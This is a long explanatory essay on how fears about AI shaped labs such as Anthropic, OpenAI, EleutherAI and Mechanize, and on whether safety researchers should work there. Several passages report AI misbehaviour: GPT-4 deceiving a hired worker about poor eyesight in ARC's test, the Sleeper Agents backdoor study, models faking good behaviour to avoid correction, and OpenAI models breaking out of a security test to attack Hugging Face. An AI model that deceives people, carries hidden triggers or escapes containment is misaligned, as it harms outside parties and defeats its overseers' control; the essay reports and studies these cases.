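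Amodei's work on the early GPT models had already largely convinced him that large models were worth building. Anthropic explained why it continued to build them in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers working on small models would never see them. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In *constitutional AI*, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, which a weak model can't do well. Anthropic argued that if the most careful researchers refused to work on the largest models, they would be studying systems that no longer resembled the dangerous ones.

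Anthropic acknowledged that this created a "difficult trade-off", because research that needs frontier models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It cited Claude as an example of restraint. It had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and it put Claude on the market only after the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Some early investors understood Amodei to have promised that Anthropic would not push the frontier, but the company described Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, as an advance on the frontier.

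The founders wrote their other conditions into the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against profit. A group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the power to choose a majority of the board. This structure is still in place, unlike DeepMind's ethics board. Critics doubt that the trustees act very independently, noting that they made some appointments late. An Anthropic employee has replied that its executives have no formal control over the board, and that the trustees are a backstop who don't need to be involved every day.

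Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He had contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Fortune calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI too, but Semafor reports that he offered to support its safety research and put in no money. He had misgivings about Anthropic from the start. He said it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "this is proliferation", since one more lab could make everyone else hurry. He turned down a board seat, later explaining that he wanted to avoid a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a charity he co-founded that campaigns against dangerous AI. He argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, because he wanted someone on the board who shared his worries.

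In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs Tallinn had funded signed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems. He wanted governments to cap the computing power a developer could use to train a model.

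Others in the community had refused to invest. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn agreed that this was a fair challenge to his own decision to invest. He had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky at the time, and the worry about signalling had made him hesitate. But he thought Anthropic's founders would otherwise have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He also gave much of his wealth to AI safety, and his investments would leave him with more to give if AI advanced very fast, which was when the money would be most needed. He did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined.

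Tallinn admitted that the last of these arguments has a practical flaw. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI arrives soon, he may not be able to turn them into donations in time. His hope of influence has also faded. In 2026 he told Hsu's podcast that individual shareholders had less and less say as Anthropic grew, and that he couldn't make any AI company do something it didn't want to do. But he was encouraged that Anthropic had delayed the general release of a powerful model, Claude Mythos. He called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies would not regulate themselves, though he had played no direct part in the decision.

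Hassabis was also an early personal investor in Anthropic, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report, even though the company was one of the new rivals that made his plan for a comfortable lead impossible.

### Did the warnings start the race?

In February 2023 Altman wrote of Yudkowsky on Twitter, "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

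Altman may have been teasing. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created, and an article reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman's message could be read as trolling. Altman also had a motive to say it, since it helps the head of an AI company if his best-known critic shares the blame. But he was in a position to know why he started OpenAI, and other sources support much of what he said about DeepMind. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Keach Hagey, 2025) links Yudkowsky to Thiel's early AI investments and to one of DeepMind's founders, and describes conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, also says that Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and won his backing there.

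These links show that Yudkowsky influenced the labs, but not necessarily through his warnings. He spent his first years in the field trying to bring about superintelligence, and the conference attracted people who were excited about it as well as people who were afraid of it. Thiel feared that the Singularity would come too slowly. If that was why he backed DeepMind, Yudkowsky helped by introducing people and making AGI seem worth funding. The warnings mattered more to Tallinn, who bought a small stake in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round, and to OpenAI, whose founders thought AI was dangerous and didn't want Google to control it.

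The rival explanation is that AI would have attracted the money anyway, since the field's main advances in these years did not depend on anyone fearing superintelligence. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a major image-recognition contest. It made errors on about 15% of the images, against 26% for the runner-up, and they had trained it on two graphics cards of a kind sold for video games. The next year Google bought their start-up, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the fear of extinction. Graphics chips kept getting faster for the price, and networks kept improving as developers trained them with more computing power. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its GPT models.

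Thiel's behaviour is further evidence that investors' attitudes changed quickly. By late 2012, according to *Book review*, he had stopped investing in DeepMind because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. The help that Altman credits to Yudkowsky was therefore most valuable from roughly 2010 to 2012, when few other investors would consider AGI. Without that help, DeepMind might have started later or not at all. But its founders could have joined Google or another large company soon afterwards, as many of the field's best researchers did.

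This explanation accounts for the heavy investment in AI better than for the timing of the chatbot race. Google had the transformer and had built conversational models, but it was slow to release them. OpenAI committed earlier and more heavily to making language models bigger. According to the same review, DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated the value of scale around 2019. Google announced its own chatbot only in response to ChatGPT. If OpenAI would not have been founded without fear of Google, as the 2015 emails suggest, then that fear probably made this stage of the race start sooner.

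It is hard to say how much this sped up AI. Yudkowsky guessed that Facebook was only about a year behind DeepMind and Anthropic, which suggests a small effect. But Facebook's researchers could learn from the leading labs' results, so the gap in 2022 could easily understate what those labs had contributed over the previous decade. A gain of a few years is plausible. Nothing in the record supports Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AI; other candidates include the Toronto researchers and the inventors of the transformer.

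Fear may also have helped the labs to hire. Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast that many talented researchers know AI could get out of hand, and that a leader who admits it has more legitimacy with them. He thought the enormous sums Mark Zuckerberg had spent on recruiting were some evidence that dismissing the risk makes hiring more expensive. If he's right, the warnings gave an advantage to companies whose leaders took them seriously, even while those companies were building what people had warned against building.

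Some people who accept that the warnings helped to create these labs don't regret it. They think companies with no interest in the risk would probably have led the field otherwise, and that a somewhat faster race was worth accepting if the people in it had at least heard the argument. Tallinn reasoned the same way when he talked about displacing money that doesn't care. This reasoning depends on the founders staying cautious despite the competition they created, and what happened to DeepMind's ethics board and OpenAI's nonprofit control is evidence against that.

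Altman's email to Musk is the clearest record of how a warning about AI could motivate someone to build it. Altman had accepted that superhuman AI might end humanity, but he did not believe anyone could stop its development. For a reader who held both views, the writings that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had meant as reasons for caution became reasons to build it before Google did.

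## Safety researchers who took jobs at AI labs

Most people who feared AI were not in a position to found an AI company, but they could choose what job to take. Their choices fall into four kinds. Some did safety work inside a lab. Others did capabilities work there because they thought it would eventually help safety. Volunteers at EleutherAI built large language models and gave them away, partly so that safety researchers could study them. In 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, an institute with close ties to the safety community, to start a company that openly tries to speed up automation. People who knew those three disagree about whether they had ever been worried about AI.

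### Safety work inside a lab

Paul Christiano, a theorist by training, joined OpenAI in 2017. He later told TIME that he spent the next four years on experiments largely because hardly anyone was doing experimental research on alignment. At OpenAI he could help start it.

His best-known project there was an early version of RLHF, a way to train AI on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, he and his co-authors, who included Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and a separate network learned to score clips in a way that predicted these choices. If two clips have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The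 robot then learned by ordinary trial and error to raise its score. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Christiano's team next tried the method on language models, around the time OpenAI was training the first GPT. He left OpenAI in January 2021. In *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021), he said he was now working full-time on ARC, a new nonprofit that would study how to get AI systems to try to do what people want.

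Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI shortly before Christiano did, and some observers took the departures together as a bad sign. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one commenter thought the first resignations made it more likely that OpenAI was increasing the risk from AI, and said that much would depend on what Christiano did. After he left, another wondered what alignment research OpenAI still had. When Christiano explained his departure to TIME, he said that "definitely the biggest thing" was wanting to return to theory. He also had less reason to stay because many of the people he worked with had gone to Anthropic. He had thought only a little about policy, but he expected that labs would need outside pressure to behave responsibly, and that it would help to have people "who aren't seen as lab partisans".

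ARC soon influenced the labs from outside. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, ARC tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without help, and found that it couldn't. In one exercise, the model persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. Christiano said his good relations with people at OpenAI and Anthropic had made such tests "particularly easy" to arrange, so his years inside a lab were still useful after he left. The testing team later became a separate organisation, METR, which lists him as a former adviser and board member. In 2024 he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he also evaluated frontier models.

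In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI, joining the board of its nonprofit foundation and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. According to the foundation's announcement, he attends the company's board only as an observer without a vote, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. In his statement he called alignment "a difficult technical problem" and said that the committee's job was harder than ever because AI had advanced so quickly.

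Christiano remains a senior technical adviser to the government, but because of the appointment he will recuse himself in that role from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government loses his help with the testing he had been doing. His seat on the committee may well be more valuable than that help, but it also makes it harder for him to be the independent outsider he described in 2023.

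Evan Hubinger joined Anthropic from MIRI in early 2023. In 2019 he had been the lead author of a paper on how a trained model might end up with a goal of its own and behave well during training only to avoid correction. A year after joining, he was leading a team that looked for flaws in Anthropic's own safety methods. The team's first major paper, *Sleeper Agents*, gave a concrete example of his earlier concern. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including RLHF. The bad behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models. *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard methods might fail to remove such behaviour, but not that it arises by accident, since the researchers had trained it in deliberately.

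Hubinger has also defended Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which requires stronger safeguards as the company's models gain more dangerous abilities. In October 2023 he argued that such policies were a better way to achieve a pause than a general call for one, because they specify in advance when a lab must stop and what would allow it to continue.

Holden Karnofsky came to the same policy as a funder. After leaving the leadership of Open Philanthropy in 2023, he wrote about "if-then commitments", promises by a developer that if a model can do some dangerous thing, then particular protections will be in place. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its safety planning, including the RSP. He has argued that a company at the frontier can work out cheap safety measures that its competitors will then copy. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was already Anthropic's president, so he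 also had a family and financial interest in the company. Those interests make his choice weaker evidence that Anthropic was the best place for somebody who fears AI, though they are no reason to doubt his own fear, which he had written about for years.

### Capabilities work for the sake of safety

Dario Amodei also began at OpenAI with safety research. In 2016 he, Christiano and others published a list of practical safety problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. But his group became famous for making language models larger, which led to GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Several of the people who did that work later co-founded Anthropic with him.

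The group's main scientific result came in January 2020, in a paper by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and others. They found that a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, fell along a smooth curve as they increased the model's size, the amount of training data or the computing power. With enough data, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore cuts its loss by about 5%, and making it a hundred times larger cuts it by about 30%. A developer could now use experiments on small models to predict the loss of a huge one before deciding whether to pay for it, though nobody could say exactly which new abilities would come with a lower loss.

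That is capabilities work by any reasonable definition, but several of the people involved have said that it grew out of safety work. In a conversation Anthropic filmed in 2024, its co-founders recalled two reasons for it. They had wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take the safety problem seriously, and they had wanted to use RLHF on language models, which weren't yet capable enough for it to work well. Christiano told TIME that language models were the natural next step after games and simulated robots, which fits the second reason.

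These recollections come from people who now run a company built on large models, and they may understate how much ordinary scientific ambition contributed to the decision. The reasons they give also don't justify everything the group did. Forecasting required careful measurement, but it didn't require publishing the results, which showed every competitor that spending more on computing power would predictably work. Research on RLHF needed better models than OpenAI had in 2018, but OpenAI didn't necessarily need to sell them to the public, as it began to do with GPT-3 in June 2020.

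### Building models in the open

OpenAI let outsiders send text to GPT-3 and read its replies, but it did not release the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Studying what happens inside a model requires the weights. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a volunteer group that met on the chat service Discord, to build a similar model and release it publicly.

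Leahy had faced a decision about releasing a model once before. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for several months because it was worried about misuse. Leahy, then a student in Munich, tried to reproduce it and announced that he would publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He still did not think this model was very dangerous, but he expected somebody to eventually build one that was, and he wanted the field to have a habit of caution by then.

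He explained why he now favoured release in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, an essay EleutherAI published in June 2021. He argued that important safety research requires access to large models, and that most people who wanted to do it did not work for a company that had one. The danger of release seemed small to him by comparison. OpenAI had already shown that a model like GPT-3 was possible and roughly how to make it, which was the most useful information, and a government or company that wanted to misuse such a model could afford to train its own. This argument applies only to models no better than existing ones, and EleutherAI stayed well within that limit. Its largest model, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

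Outside researchers did use the models. One group used EleutherAI's GPT-J, among other models, to find where a network stores individual facts and to change them. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models with 154 snapshots of each saved during training, so that researchers could see when an ability appeared. But EleutherAI also helped people who had no interest in safety. It had assembled the Pile, a large collection of text, to train its models. Microsoft and Nvidia used parts of the Pile for a model three times the size of GPT-3, and Meta used the Pile's books to help train the first LLaMA. The maker of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, reportedly built it on GPT-J.

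None of these companies needed EleutherAI to enter the field, and they could have gathered their own text at some expense, so the acceleration was probably modest. The benefit to safety is also hard to measure, because Meta and others later released much stronger models that researchers could have studied instead. EleutherAI's main contribution was to make this kind of research possible two or three years sooner.

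The founders soon moved to organisations that worked on alignment more directly. Gao took a safety job at OpenAI. In March 2022 Leahy and Black, with Gabriel Alfour, founded Conjecture, whose strict secrecy was almost the opposite of EleutherAI's approach. Alfour and a colleague at Conjecture wrote *AGI in sight*. Leahy became one of the best-known opponents of the race to build AGI, and by the end of 2023 he was calling on governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. In 2024 he and several co-authors published *The Compendium*, a long argument that the companies racing to AGI were on course to cause human extinction.

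His views on openness changed more clearly than his views on advancing the frontier. He had never argued that anyone should advance the frontier, and his case for releasing models depended on staying behind it. In 2021 he thought that sharing a large model would mostly help the people trying to make AI safe. By the time of Conjecture's secrecy policy a year later, he was more worried about who else sharing would help.

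### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Epoch AI, which Tamay Besiroglu co-founded in 2022, collects data on trends in AI, such as how much computing power developers use, and builds tests of what models can do. People who worry about AI rely heavily on its figures, and Open Philanthropy has been a major funder. In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues from Epoch, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced Mechanize, a company that would supply what developers needed for "the full automation of the economy". The founders pointed out that workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, and said they wanted to realise the benefits of automating all of that work as soon as possible.

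Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI models but does not train models itself. In these workplaces, a model has to complete a task, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a fault in one. Software grades the attempt, and the lab training the model uses the grade as a reward. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) described Anthropic as a reported customer. If that is right, Anthropic was buying training material from a company that many safety researchers were denouncing.

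The announcement drew angry replies from the public and researchers. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described social media users attacking Besiroglu for wanting to replace human workers. *You Better Mechanize*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collected reactions from people worried about AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute praised the founders' work at Epoch but called the company one more entrant in the race to AGI. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, compared automating everything as soon as possible with building superintelligence as soon as possible, both without a plan for the consequences.

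Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, criticised the safety community more broadly. He thought it was good at identifying what gives people power over AI, and that this kept leading somebody to seize that power as fast as they could. A test that shows what AI cannot yet do warns regulators, but it also gives developers a target. Epoch had already run into this problem with FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics questions. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the set and had access to most of it. Besiroglu apologised for not being more open about this.

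Not everyone objected. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, wanted companies to build specialised systems instead of general superintelligence, and at first he saw Mechanize as a step in that direction. Ngo replied that its plans were among the least specialised he had ever heard a company describe. He was surely right, because an AI that can carry out long, vaguely defined tasks and work with others is useful in nearly every job, including AI research.

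The evidence is too thin to say that Mechanize's three founders all once accepted the norm and then abandoned it. Besiroglu told Ngo that they had never been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over the years, agreed, saying that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration, and that he did not feel betrayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought they had clearly presented themselves as caring about safety, but the statement he quoted came from Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, who did not join Mechanize. In a later discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one participant believed that the founders had held much the same views long before they started the company. Another had found a two-year-old comment in which Barnett made similar predictions but took a different attitude to them.

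Besiroglu and Erdil's decision makes sense on their own assumptions. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, they said they did not expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until 2040 or later. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed, but he thought that anyone who believed this and expected the safety problems to be fairly easy would naturally want to start such a company. If superintelligence is not coming soon, automating ordinary jobs looks much like previous economic growth.

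Six months later, the founders gave their fullest defence in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that people have very little control over which technologies they end up with. Inventors often make the same discovery independently once the groundwork exists. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Civilisations that had no contact with each other both developed irrigation, writing and professional armies. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States nearly did with nuclear power, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else could do the same job.

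Barnett and colleagues treated human cloning, one of Katja Grace's examples of restraint, as a real but weak exception. They argued that a country that cloned its most gifted people would have to wait decades for any advantage, so countries have lost little by abstaining, whereas an economy run by AI would pull ahead quickly. From this they concluded that full automation is inevitable, and that people should speed it up because it could bring enormous wealth and cures for diseases that are killing people now.

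Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute. He rejected its determinism and argued that people can still choose which technologies to develop first, which is Bostrom's principle of differential development. Mechanize's essay leaves room for this reply, because the company accepts that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and denies only that anyone can give it up for good. Most people who follow the norm are trying to gain time, so they can agree that AI is inevitable and still object to bringing it sooner. Mechanize's case for haste depends on its claim that fast automation would be good, but its essay spends only a few paragraphs on that claim and does not discuss whether AI might escape human control.

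By August 2026 Google was in talks to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The deal went through by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers joined Google DeepMind, where most of them work on training models. Mechanize is expected to continue with a new chief executive.

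### How many safety researchers work in labs

Nobody has a reliable count of the people working on AI safety. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese published an estimate of about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He listed AI safety organisations and added up his estimates of how many full-time staff each had on the problem. By these estimates, the field more than doubled in three years, though some of the increase may be because McAleese's list was more complete.

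Both totals combine people in labs with people outside them. Separating the two is mostly guesswork, since labs rarely publish the size of their safety teams and the numbers depend on who counts as a safety researcher. A lab may well describe using RLHF to stop a chatbot from insulting customers as safety work, but the engineer doing it is not necessarily working to prevent a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, counted only people working on the safety of AGI when he told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had gone from about 30 to about 16. His estimate covers one lab and is more than two years old.

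Even on these rough numbers, the field is small enough for a single employer's hiring to matter. A lab that recruits 30 of the roughly 600 technical researchers has hired 5% of the world's supply. Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic, considers it a real concern that the company is absorbing too much of this talent. Its employees may come to think alike or become reluctant to criticise it in public, and some of them would be more useful in governments, nonprofits or other labs. He thought his own work on Claude's character was an exception because he could do it much better at Anthropic than elsewhere, but he accepted that joining made the concentration a little worse.

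## The case for refusing to work at AI labs

Some people who fear AI think none of these researchers should work at a lab. Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer who now works on communications at MIRI, published *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* on 11 June 2025, after several promising software engineers asked him whether they should work at one. He always tells them no, even if they plan to do only safety work.

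### The argument and its premises

Rogero's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A frontier lab's main output is research that makes AI more powerful and brings superhuman machines sooner.
2. No lab is on track to solve the hard problems of aligning such machines.
3. Until somebody solves them, bringing superhuman AI sooner brings human extinction closer.
4. Most safety work at a lab "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the training of ever larger models, and leaves the hard problems alone.

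He concludes that even a safety job at an AI lab usually adds to the danger. He calls this a very strong default, so he allows for exceptions but doesn't expect many.

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 supports what he says about the labs' main output. In July its models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. OpenAI took steps to pause training while it investigated. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. This is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence that any one lab brings superhuman AI much closer, since a rival might have built the same thing soon afterwards.

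Even people who run safety teams at the labs accept that nobody knows how to align superhuman AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher in Nolan's headline, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and two of his colleagues publicly backed parts of what he said. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both men agree with Rogero about the state of the science but still worked at Anthropic when they wrote this, so they must disagree with him about what a worried person should do.

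Much of that disagreement is about whether safety work at a lab does more good than harm. Rogero gives several examples of how it can help a lab scale. RLHF made chatbots marketable. *Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might show engineers how to make one more efficient. Tests for dangerous abilities give developers a score to improve. *Scalable oversight* uses AI to help people supervise systems too capable for them to check unaided, and Rogero objects that it relies on building AI as good as human researchers before anyone has aligned it. Of these, only RLHF has clearly made a large commercial difference, and the others are mostly warnings about what could happen.

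Remmelt Ellen (2024) had already gone further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. He argued that safety researchers cannot catch up with their colleagues, because engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and no general method could contain all the resulting interactions. He also warned that a manager can order employees to do work they never signed up for, and dismiss them if they refuse. His example was a rumour that Google had made DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing its Gemini model for release. He had heard this third-hand and said he couldn't confirm it.

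In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of the claim about safety work. They gave each of many language models a single score for general capability, then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many of the benchmarks followed it closely. A lab could therefore train a bigger model, see it score higher on, say, a truthfulness test, and report this as progress on safety. Other benchmarks did not follow the pattern, and more capable models did worse on some, such as those that measure knowledge useful for building weapons. The study gives good reason to distrust some claims of progress, but it doesn't show that safety researchers speed AI up, and its warning applies equally to researchers outside the labs.

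Critics accused Rogero of being selectively fatalistic. If the labs have even a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, they said, one researcher who raised it to 20.01% would have done an enormous amount of good. Another reader replied with his own invented numbers. Suppose people outside the labs have an 80% chance of finding a solution if they get enough time, and a solution from either side is enough. If the two chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 1 − (0.8 × 0.2), or 84%. The researcher's extra 0.01 percentage points help only in the 20% of cases where the outsiders fail, so she adds just 0.002 points overall. If she also helps her lab move faster, the outsiders have less time, and a drop of only 0.0025 points in their chance would cancel the good she did.

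The answer depends heavily on the outsiders' chance of success. If that chance were only 5%, it would take a fall of about 0.012 points to cancel her contribution, nearly five times as much. Refusing therefore makes most sense to people who have faith in research outside the labs, as Rogero does. He told one reader that humanity could produce a "Manual of Flawless Alignment" given time, and that a lab's ordinary engineers could probably follow it. His main critic thought that theoretical approaches were almost certain to fail and that successful alignment would look like normal work on training large models, which is easiest to do at a lab.

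All four premises are factual claims, but some are much easier to test than others. Anyone with access to a lab's accounts could work out how it divides its staff and computing power between safety and capabilities. A historian could, with time, trace which safety results ended up in products. But the decisive test of whether a lab can align superintelligence would involve building a superintelligence, so nobody can run it safely. For now people have to extrapolate from weaker models, and the attack on Hugging Face is a bad sign.

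### Safety staff as reassurance

Some safety research is of no use for making AI more powerful, and someone who does only that might think she is doing no harm. Ellen would disagree, because he thinks employing her helps the company whatever she discovers. A company that says its product might kill everyone still needs engineers who are willing to work there and politicians who are willing to leave it alone. A well-known safety team makes both more likely, because it suggests that competent people have the danger under control, even if the team is making no progress. The effect is probably strongest when the researchers are sincere and widely respected, so those with the best motives may do the most to protect the company.

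Ellen calls this safety-washing, by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. He says it helps labs hire idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to the public. It can happen without anyone lying. Some critics also apply the word to sincere research whose conclusions have drifted towards what suits the employer.

Coxon's career fits the claim about hiring. According to Queally, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He did capabilities work in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. So a reputation that safety staff had helped to earn brought Anthropic someone who could make its models stronger. But Coxon had been doing the same work at OpenAI, so Anthropic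 gained roughly what OpenAI lost, and he left within the year. Tallinn's impression that leaders who admit the danger find it easier to recruit also supports the claim, though we can't tell from two men's experience how common this is.

The evidence about lobbying is less direct. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology companies had lobbied to weaken SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Legislators removed a reference to outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans. That is evidence that the lobbying succeeded, but not that anyone used safety staff to do it.

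Anthropic's part in SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, is closer to what Ellen describes. In July 2024 the company asked the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, to drop a proposed new regulator and to prevent the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. But in August Dario Amodei told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill likely outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic's reputation for caution probably made it more persuasive both when it sought to weaken the bill and when it supported the amended version. The governor vetoed the bill anyway.

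Defenders of the labs reply that visible safety work also leads the public to demand more of other companies. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, and SB 53 later required the largest developers to have one. The law also discourages the most blatant safety-washing. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* explains that a company may not retaliate against any employee who reports it for making false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. A critic can answer that the law mostly required what the leading companies were already doing.

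OpenAI has since asked California for stronger rules, including monitoring models during training for signs that they could breach another organisation's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* treats this as a reversal and says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it fought that year was SB 1047. OpenAI made the request after the attack on Hugging Face, which probably did more to prompt it than anything the safety staff had said.

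Hubinger's and Marks's public statements are harder to fit with the idea that safety staff reassure people. These two Anthropic safety leads said that the technology could kill everyone and that nobody could reliably control it, and journalists paid attention because of where they worked. A refuser might say that their staying at Anthropic reassured people more than their warnings alarmed them, since people tend to assume that nobody would go on helping to build something he thought that dangerous. It's hard to say which effect is larger without studying how legislators and recruits react.

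Some people who want everyone to quit don't think the companies would miss their safety staff much. Holly Elmore (2025), who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, made one of the bluntest appeals to quit in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*. When a reader asked her what would happen if altruistic employees all left at once, she expected almost nothing to change at the labs. If she's right, safety staff can't be giving the companies much cover, because losing that cover would hurt the companies.

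Elmore's main argument for quitting is that people could then speak freely. In the discussion under her post, she argued that lab jobs keep worried people quiet because some have signed confidentiality agreements, some want to stay employable, and others don't want to criticise their friends. She thought this silence did more harm than safety staff did good by being "in the room". OpenAI's old exit agreements, which forbade departing staff to disparage the company, are strong evidence for her argument. Lab employees have become less silent since she wrote. Nolan reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

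### Staying inside to sound the alarm

Some people at the labs say privately that they would blow the whistle if they saw a catastrophe coming. Outsiders might not be able to give that warning, because a lab can use its most dangerous models internally long before it releases them. Rogero sympathises with this plan but doubts it would work.

He points out that labs worry about leaks. They will probably reserve their most sensitive information for senior researchers and restrict it further as the stakes rise, so a new recruit is unlikely to learn more than the people who already plan to speak up. One of Ellen's readers suggested taking a capabilities job instead, because safety staff may not hear about everything a company is developing. The reader also thought colleagues would find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose whole job is safety.

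Californian law makes whistleblowing riskier for people in capabilities jobs. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. But when a catastrophic risk breaks no law, it protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It's unclear exactly who that includes, but a pretraining researcher could easily be left out. Early drafts also covered contractors and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

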